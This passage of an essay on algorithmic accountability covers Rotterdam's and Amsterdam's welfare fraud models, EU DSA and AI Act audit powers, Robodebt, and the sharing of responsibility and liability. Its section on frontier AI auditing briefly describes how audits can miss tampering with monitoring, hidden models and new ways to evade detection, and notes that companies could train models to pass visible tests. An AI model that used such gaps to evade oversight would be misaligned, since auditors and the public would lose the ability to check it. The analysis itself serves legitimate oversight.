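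The real records let the reporters separate the effect of a trait from the effects of other traits that tend to accompany it. Parents were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7. But when the reporters changed every record to show one child and left everything else the same, the factor was only 1.09. Most of the difference therefore came from other facts that tend to accompany parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. The reporters could not have learned this from the model alone, because it doesn't record which facts occur together in real people.

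The records, which covered 12,707 people the city had already investigated, also suggested why the model might be unreliable. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a republished WIRED article, reports that only 52 of them were under 27, when a representative sample would have included about 880. Yet youth raised the score more than anything else. The model also treated every caseworker's comment as a 1 and every blank field as a 0, so "shows desire to achieve results" counted the same as "shows no desire to achieve results".

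The reporters could not find out whether the model was wrong more often about some groups than others, because the city withheld the labels showing whether investigators had found that each person broke the rules. Suppose the model flags 125 of 1,000 women and 100 of 1,000 men. If investigators find violations by 40 of the flagged women and 32 of the flagged men, the model is right about 32% of the people it flags in each group. If they find violations by only 25 of the flagged women, it is right about 20% of the women it flags and 32% of the men. Without the labels, the reporters could not tell these cases apart. Even the labels might not have settled the question, because the city had investigated some people because of anonymous tips or checks on particular groups, and it did not say how it had selected each person.

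Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50% better than random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who looked at the evaluation, called the model "essentially random guessing", which is a little harsh. The city's random checks found a violation in 21% of cases, so a 50% improvement would bring this to about 32%. Roughly two thirds of the people selected would still have done nothing wrong, and an investigation could involve officials searching their laundry and counting their toothbrushes.

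Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021 after an outside review and its own tests found problems, and it accepted the reporters' overall findings. This openness was unusual. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that France's social security agency, CNAF, confirmed it had never audited its model for bias. Even with Rotterdam's openness, the public needed six years and a stroke of luck to get a full picture of how the city's system worked, according to The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023).

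### Auditing whole AI companies

A frontier AI company, meaning one whose models are among the most capable available, has much more to inspect than Rotterdam did. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a group that includes Casper, warn that an audit can be right about one model and still mislead people about the company. The company may also have unreleased research models, versions customised for particular clients, and internal tools with more permissions than its public product. They propose four levels of audit, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

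| Level | Main access | Rough cost | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Some model internals, samples of logs, safety documents and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Hidden models and training runs |
| AAL-3 | The internals of every model, the training data and continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
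| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways to evade detection |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At AAL-2, auditors would rerun some of the company's internal tests to check that it had reported the results accurately, and would verify that the model they examined was the one in use. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible when Brundage and colleagues wrote.

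The proposal adopts the idea of secure access and adds that the company should not be able to watch the auditors' tests, because it could then train its models to pass them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both sides' secrets, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Auditors should count a refusal of access without good reason against the company, as financial auditors do. Several of the more than forty authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would benefit from more demand for audits. The cost figures are the authors' own rough estimates.

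Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that leading AI companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, OpenAI has endorsed a measure that would make third-party reviews compulsory.

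How much these audits can establish will depend on the access each company grants. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations will lead to meaningful oversight. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a "giant loophole" in the White House deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited assessments, so this is partly a sales pitch. But Brundage and colleagues also want a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They model it on the board that oversees financial auditors in the United States.

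### What European authorities can demand

In the European Union, some of this access is already a legal right. The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU population, or about 45 million people, use each month. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list of these services in August 2026, counting ChatGPT as a search engine.

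Each of these services must pay for an independent audit at least once a year and give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, or audited it for more than ten years in a row.

Regulators can also demand data and require a company to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. This is more useful than a right to source code alone, because it covers the company's reasons and its experiments. In January 2025, for example, the Commission asked X for internal documents about its recommender system and recent changes to it. It also ordered the company to preserve documents about future changes until the end of the year, so that investigators would still have a record of the old system if X replaced it.

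Vetted researchers can request non-public data to study systemic risks, such as threats to elections or to children's well-being. A company can ask the regulator to change a request if answering it would create a serious security risk or expose trade secrets, but it must propose another way to provide suitable data. Researchers have a separate right to data that is already public on a platform.

The EU's AI Act covers many systems outside the DSA, including some that public authorities use, and it makes source code a last resort. For a high-risk system, the authority that enforces the Act can obtain the documentation and the data that the provider used to train and test it. The authority can demand the source code only with a reasoned request, and only if both of these conditions hold:

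- It needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements.
- It has exhausted the tests and checks that it can make with the provider's data and documentation, or they have proved insufficient.

The authority must then keep the code confidential. Casper and colleagues report that Google lobbied over the draft Act in 2021, claiming there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code. They call this claim unsubstantiated.

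The Act's order makes sense for a learned model like Rotterdam's, because the data and the trained model revealed far more than the code. It suits handwritten programs less well. An authority that began with the documentation for New York's DNA software would have had no reason to suspect that an undisclosed function discarded evidence, and might have concluded that its checks were sufficient.

The power also has little practical use yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as hiring and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. On that timetable, an authority could not demand the code of a benefits score until December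 2027, because the requirements it would be checking do not apply before then.

The Act has separate rules for providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the information a provider has supplied is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. For these evaluations, it can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

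### What the DSA audits have found

Platforms published their first DSA audits in late 2024, and the results look very different depending on whether one counts platforms or opinions. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that in the second round, in 2025, 19 platforms received negative opinions, one received a positive opinion, and one received a positive opinion with comments. KPMG (2026), which sells such audits, found that 79% of opinions in that round were positive and 6% negative, compared with 72% and 11% a year earlier.

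Nearly every platform can fail its audit even when nearly 80% of the auditors' opinions are positive, because auditors give a separate opinion on each obligation and failing one is enough for a negative result overall. If a platform had 40 obligations and an independent 6% chance of failing each, it would have a 92% chance (1 − 0.94⁴⁰) of failing at least one. Neither the number of failed audits nor the share of positive opinions is therefore a good measure of how serious the failures were.

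DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) found that the first auditors of platforms' duties to assess and reduce systemic risks mostly checked procedures and paperwork, such as whether a platform had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a countermeasure. X was the only company to receive any negative opinions on these duties. A platform could pass a check of its paperwork with a countermeasure that doesn't work. Auditing the welfare office this way would mean confirming that it has a policy on fairness to tenants without counting its visits.

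For four companies, auditors declined to give an opinion on some of these duties because the Commission was already investigating. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) argues that the law provides no such exemption. Auditors can remove sensitive information from the public version of a report, but they still have to assess the duties. The refusals are especially unhelpful because the Commission tends to investigate where it suspects the most serious problems. On TikTok's "rabbit holes", for instance, the Commission had to build its own case.

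Companies have been publishing the 2026 reports since late November, and not all are out yet. Scott and Jahangir (2026) say in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that the reports still don't address whether companies are keeping their users safe. Most companies now compare their child protection measures with the Commission's 2025 guidelines, which at least gives auditors a clearer standard. Some figures are still hard to interpret. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but it was unclear whether this covered all such videos on the platform.

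In its 2026 report on Pornhub, the auditor FTI Consulting rejected the company's reasons for again declining to verify the age of all its visitors. Pornhub had argued that doing so would drive people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. FTI rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors, as it had in 2025. An auditor can evidently criticise the company that pays it, but Pornhub did not introduce the checks after the 2025 rating.

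### The charge of audit-washing

The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses "audit-washing" for audits that let a company claim credit without doing the work. An inadequate audit can be worse than none, because it makes people stop asking questions. The paper cites Google, which submitted an outside privacy assessment suggesting perfect compliance for a period in which courts had ruled against it on several services. Such assessments measure a company against its own goals rather than an external standard.

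Good auditors are not enough if the company can reject their proposals. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018 under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups. The 89-page final report described some of the company's decisions as "significant setbacks for civil rights". Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, replied that the company would adopt more of the proposals, but not all of them. It was not obliged to adopt any. This audit was mostly about Facebook's policies rather than its algorithms, but a company could respond to an audit of an algorithm in the same way.

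The DSA is stronger on this point, because a company that receives a negative opinion must report within a month how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or justify not following them. The Commission can also fine companies that break the law. But each company still chooses and pays its own auditor, and an auditor that is too strict may lose the client. Under Brundage and colleagues' scheme, someone other than the audited company must pay from AAL-3 upwards. The evidence so far doesn't show that payment has biased DSA audits. The narrow scope of the first audits could also be due to inexperience or to the vagueness of "systemic risk".

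### Researchers still waiting for data

Vetted researchers don't depend on platforms for their fees, so they could check what the auditors miss. The detailed rules for requesting non-public data took effect on 29 October 2025. Almost eleven months later, regulators had not approved any requests, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, that Bruns (2026) summarises in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

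The application procedure explains some of the delay. Researchers must belong to an academic institution, have no commercial interest in the work, and show that they can't get the data elsewhere. They must also have plans for protecting the data and meet formal security standards. The regulator in the country where the platform is based, usually Ireland, decides on each application and may send it back several times.

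Applicants must also name data they have never seen. Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller described these as underdeveloped and highly superficial. For X, researchers can use the 13 dead ends that Bekavac and Mayer found in its code as a list of things to request. No comparable list exists for platforms that have published no code.

Access to public data is supposed to be simpler, but platforms disagree about what counts as public and have very different application procedures. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access. Each DSA request covers only one platform, so a team comparing TikTok's recommendations with YouTube's has to apply twice. Weller advises researchers to combine DSA requests with scraping and data donation.

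## Who answers for a system nobody fully understands

Knowing how a system behaves does not always allow people to hold its operator to account, contrary to the seventh premise of the case for disclosure. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is an example. The government used it to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. It estimated each person's fortnightly income by dividing their yearly income from tax records by 26, a rule anyone could understand.

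Suppose somebody earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost the job, and claimed unemployment benefit for the second half, correctly reporting no income. The rule spread the A$26,000 evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, so this person appeared to have failed to report A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit. The government then demanded repayment unless the person could prove otherwise.

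Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this use of averages might be unlawful, and tribunal members began ruling against it in 2017. Each ruling cancelled one person's debt but left the rule in place. The scheme's critics had understood the rule for years but had no power to stop it, and the government did not give way until it conceded a Federal Court test case in November 2019. A judge later found that it had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

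### Seeing and governing

Ananny and Crawford describe ten limits of transparency in *Seeing without knowing*. One is that disclosure often works by shaming organisations, which has little effect on those that can endure it. Their example is data brokers, companies that trade in personal information and have so far withstood calls for openness. An organisation can also obey a disclosure rule by releasing so much material that nobody finds the part that matters.

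Full disclosure gives only a snapshot of a system that is complex or keeps changing. A program might calculate a proxy for a person's race, use it, and delete it from memory, leaving no record for anyone to request. Even insiders with full access may be unable to explain a failure. When Google's Photos app labelled Black people as gorillas, the company's engineers could not say precisely where the fault lay.

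Ananny and Crawford want people to look across a system instead of inside it. For the fraud score, that would mean tracing a visit back through the decision records and asking at each step who could have changed the result. They make a conceptual argument and don't measure how often disclosure fails. They also accept that holding a system to account may require access to its code.

*Transparent to whom* adds that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience. Robodebt had such an audience in its lawyers, tribunal members and claimants, so an audience is not enough unless someone in it can impose consequences.

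### The problem of many hands

Even a court with full powers has to decide who should answer for a system. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) describes the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Thompson thought the usual responses, blaming the person at the top or blaming everybody, both distort what responsibility means.

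*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) applies the problem of many hands to machine learning. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who co-wrote it, had argued in 1996 that computers create four barriers to accountability: many hands, treating bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for what it does.

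Thompson's own answer is to judge individuals by whether they helped cause the harm and whether they could have acted otherwise. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) uses these tests to reject some common excuses. An official can't be excused by saying "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because every colleague could say the same and nobody would be responsible. An executive who says they didn't know about a particular mistake may still be at fault if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely.

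Thompson concedes that after an oil spill or a financial crisis, the harm can exceed everything that investigators can fairly blame on individuals. He therefore proposes naming overseers in advance, with a duty to monitor how the organisation works and to change it or recommend changes. If they neglect that duty, it will be clear who is to blame. The overseers need to be independent and know the organisation well, which is difficult because the people who know it best usually depend on it.

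### One visit and three organisations

Responsibility is harder to assign when the people involved work for different organisations. Suppose the welfare office buys its address data from one company and its scoring model from another. A household has moved once and returned one form late. The data supplier mistakes a renumbered flat for a second move. The model provider retrains its model, which raises the weight for a move from 0.2 to 0.3. The office lowers its threshold from 1.2 to 1 because it has hired more investigators. The household now scores 2 × 0.3 for the moves plus 0.5 for the late form, a total of 1.1, and gets a visit.

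| Organisation | What it changed | Result without that change |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | One move became two | 0.8 against a threshold of 1, no visit |
| Model provider | Weight for a move rose from 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.9 against a threshold of 1, no visit |
| Welfare office | Threshold fell from 1.2 to 1 | 1.1 against a threshold of 1.2, no visit |

Each organisation can truthfully say that the visit would not have happened without the other two. But if the supplier had recorded four moves and the provider had raised the weight to 0.6, either of these bigger errors alone would have caused the visit (4 × 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.3, and 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1). Each company could then claim that its own error made no difference. Under Thompson's causal test, an action still counts as a cause if it would have been necessary without the other sufficient cause.

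Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that most work on accountability wrongly assumes a single organisation is in control. They describe an "accountability horizon", the point in the chain beyond which a participant can't see. The data supplier may not know that its records feed a fraud score, and the office may not know how the provider trained the model. Often nobody knows enough about both to assess the risk properly. Outsiders know even less. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that the relationships between these organisations remain poorly documented.

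Contracts can make this worse, because providers that keep the right to change a service also disclaim liability for what happens when customers use it. Cobbe and colleagues also criticised the draft of the EU's AI Act because it could make a customer responsible for training and testing that only the provider could control. The final Act partly addresses this by generally requiring the original provider to cooperate and supply the necessary information if a customer puts a system to a new high-risk use.

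*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests dividing responsibility according to what each organisation contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, without reducing the responsibility of the regulated organisation that uses the system. This is a sensible way for the three organisations to share the cost, but it would serve the household poorly because the household cannot investigate all three. The household could instead bring its complaint to the office, which chose both suppliers, and the office could then recover money from the suppliers.

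### The fallacy of inscrutability

Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that people can govern a system that nobody understands. Somebody decided that the system was good enough for its purpose, and others can demand the reasons for that decision even if they can't trace how the system produced each result.

Kroll describes two ways of understanding a system. One is to study its design: what it was for, who set the requirements, which alternatives they rejected and why. The other is to measure its inputs, outputs and effects. Neither requires fully understanding how the system works internally. Patients can't inspect a surgeon's brain, but a court can still ask whether the surgeon followed accepted practice. Kroll also notes that aircraft, though very complex, have robust safety guarantees because their engineers design them to meet requirements that must always hold.

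An operator that can't answer these questions has therefore made a choice, because it could have kept records, run tests or bought a simpler system. Kroll argues that deploying inadequate technology is malpractice, and that calling its effects unforeseeable amounts to apologising for them in advance.

Cobbe and colleagues' work raises a difficulty for Kroll's assumption that a system's creators and operators have judged it fit for its use. In a supply chain, the provider may have judged a model fit for general use, while the office assumed that the provider had tested it for benefits claims. Kroll could fairly reply that a national tax authority with its own engineers should not use a model without checking it. But a small council that gets the same standard contract as everyone else may have no way to check, and its only real choice may be whether to use the model at all.

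Kroll claims only that there is always enough to examine to judge the people who built and deployed the system, which is a more modest claim than the title suggests. His argument does not solve the earlier technical problems, because knowing what a designer intended does not reveal how a neural network will treat an unusual case.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested this approach under unusually good conditions. The city spent five years and hundreds of thousands of euros on Smart Check, a model that flagged welfare applications for investigation. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city consulted academics, corrected the model when early tests revealed ethnic bias, and chose an explainable algorithm over more opaque ones. It also consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project.

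The city then tried Smart Check on real applications. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) reports that some biases remained, including one against women. The model was also no better than the caseworkers it was meant to replace, and the city abandoned it.

A model can pass an honestly run test and still fail in use if the applicants change. Suppose a model wrongly flags 20% of single mothers, 10% of other women and 12% of men. If single mothers are a fifth of the women in the old files used for the test, the rate for women is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 10% = 12%, the same as for men. If half of the women who apply during the pilot are single mothers, the rate for women rises to 15%.

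Amsterdam's conduct is hard to call malpractice. The city tested the model, corrected it, measured the results of a pilot and stopped. Kroll says a mistake is malpractice only if more responsible behaviour could have avoided the harm. Yet the biased model exposed some applicants to scrutiny they would have avoided under a fair one.

*The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) describes Nissenbaum's view that people can be accountable for something without being to blame for it, as when their pet or their machine causes damage. Amsterdam could therefore owe the affected applicants an explanation and a remedy even if nobody there deserves punishment.

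Lechterman also warns that accountability can check conduct against a standard but can't supply the standard. The Pulitzer Center version of the Amsterdam story contrasts two people who disagreed about what the city should have been trying to do. De Koning saw Smart Check as progress towards a fairer and more transparent welfare system. De Zwart thought it threatened recipients' rights in a way that no technical adjustment could fix. If De Zwart is right, the mistake was starting the project, and better tests would not have corrected it.

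### Fuller disclosure

One response is to require operators to disclose more. Public bodies are the obvious place to start because they have power over people who can't go elsewhere. But the evidence on existing disclosure duties is discouraging.

The Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* explains why the US Freedom of Information Act often fails to provide access to algorithms. The Act covers only records that an agency controls, and a company that licenses software to an agency may keep control of the code. Companies can also claim that code or data is a trade secret. The essay cites a study in which nearly half of 157 federal uses of AI came from commercial vendors or partnerships with them. However, litigants did obtain a computer model that the Environmental Protection Agency had used to set greenhouse gas policy.

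Governments have also tried publishing lists of their systems. In December 2023, the US Government Accountability Office found incomplete or inaccurate entries in the AI inventories of 15 of the 20 agencies that had compiled one. Britain made a similar register compulsory for central government departments in early 2024, but a parliamentary committee reported that the register held only 33 records in January 2025. These counts measure compliance but don't show whether any published entry led a department to change a decision.

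Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register was fairly informative. It said that Smart Check used 15 data points, that an employee would check its results, and that the city had analysed its bias. But the entry could only describe what the city hoped the pilot would do. To examine what happened, reporters needed several versions of the model and data on real applicants, which the city disclosed after a public records request, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

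Disclosure of this kind lets outsiders check an operator's claims, which is a good reason to require it. The most serious objection is that it leaves all the work to them, since a claimant must find the information, understand it and persuade someone with power to act. Commercial requesters, who can afford to do this, already make most US freedom-of-information requests. The Knight essay proposes making openness a condition of government contracts, which would at least stop vendors from withholding information the public has paid for.

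### Interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would restrict which models operators may use. In a 2019 paper, she argued against relying on "black box" models for high-stakes decisions and then using a second program to explain them. The second program is a simplified model of the first, so if it matches the original 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%. If it always matched, the operator could use it instead of the original.

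Rudin also disputes that readable models must be less accurate. She gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest within two years for anyone who meets one of these conditions:

- They have more than three prior offences.
- They are 21 to 23 years old and have two or three prior offences.
- They are male and 18 to 20 years old.

Cynthia Rudin reports that a short list of rules based on age, sex and prior offenses is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts. Anyone can read the rules and object, for instance, that they treat young men differently from young women. She proposes that for some high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. De Laat would prefer interpretable models even if they were somewhat less accurate.

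Amsterdam's experience is a strong argument against relying on explainable models alone, because its model was explainable and still treated women worse in practice. Robodebt's rule was more readable than a learned model, and it was unlawful. Readability doesn't prevent bad rules, but it helps people find and contest them.

De Laat's stronger version also has a drawback when the opaque model is better. Suppose a readable model misses 8 of every 100 tumours in medical scans and a neural network misses 5. Choosing the readable model so that doctors can follow its reasoning would then mean missing three more tumours in every 100. Rudin's rule suits a benefits score with 15 inputs much better, because a simple model often does just as well on data of that kind.

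### Judging the operator's process

A regulator could instead judge how the operator behaved. This follows from Kroll's comparison with medicine. The welfare office would have to state what the score was for, test it on each group of claimants, record its reasons for the threshold, and stop using it if the results were bad. Thompson's overseer would suit this approach, as a named official with the authority to switch the score off.

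This approach can work for systems that nobody fully understands, and it rewards operators for looking for problems. But there is hardly any standard for what counts as sufficiently responsible behaviour, a question Kroll admits was "almost entirely unexplored" when he wrote. Cooper and colleagues add that standards of care help people judge conduct but don't guarantee accountability. An operator can complete every document and still ignore the test results, and the first DSA audits mostly checked paperwork.

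The Knight essay criticizes the 2016 paper by Kroll and colleagues on more political grounds. It argues that if accountability means explaining a procedure and proving that one followed it, developers keep most of the discretion and the public has no say. The criticism fits Amsterdam, where the city went ahead with the pilot even though welfare recipients had taken part in the process and objected.

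People harmed by a careful operator also get nothing under a process standard. If Amsterdam met the standard, the women Smart Check wrongly flagged would have no claim.

### Liability for outcomes

Liability law can compensate people harmed by an algorithm. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, the problem of many hands has already led to arguments for strict liability, under which an operator pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless.

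The difference from ordinary negligence is easiest to see with a formula that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

$$B < P \times L$$

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose the welfare office wrongly stops benefits for 50 households a year, and each loses €2,000. A second officer could prevent 40 of these errors for €60,000. That would save €80,000, so the office is negligent if it doesn't hire one. Preventing the last 10 would cost another €30,000 and save only €20,000, so the office may reasonably leave them. Under negligence, those 10 households bear the loss. Under strict liability, the office pays them €20,000.

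The office still wouldn't buy the second precaution, because paying compensation is cheaper. In this example, strict liability changes who bears the remaining loss but not how careful the office is. It also means nobody has to establish how the model works in order to decide whether the office was at fault.

The household must still prove that the system caused its loss, which may be impossible if only the operator has the records. If the burden of proof is on the operator instead, the operator loses the case when nobody can explain what happened. This gives the operator, which can make the system less opaque, a financial reason to do so.

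The EU has moved partway towards this. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A court can presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence it was ordered to, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. But the directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, not discrimination or a purely financial loss such as a stopped benefit. It also mainly targets manufacturers, so a welfare office that only uses the software would rarely be liable under it.

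Liability is hardest to establish when a harm is visible only in statistics. In the hypothetical pilot, the model wrongly flagged 15 of every 100 women and 12 of every 100 men. If it had treated women as it treated men, it would still have flagged 12 of those 15 women. The chance that any one of them was flagged because of the disparity is therefore only 3 in 15, or 20%, which is too low to prove her case on the balance of probabilities. Reversing the burden of proof doesn't help her, because the operator can show an 80% chance that the model would have flagged her anyway. A court could award each of the 15 women a fifth of full compensation, or let them sue as a group.

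In discrimination cases, courts can avoid the problem by examining the system instead of the individual decision. In 1989 the European Court of Justice considered a pay system at the Danish company Danfoss under which employees could not tell why their pay differed. Men earned 6.85% more than women on average. The court held that a woman only had to show such a difference across a fairly large number of employees, not how the system set her pay. The employer then had to prove that the system did not discriminate.
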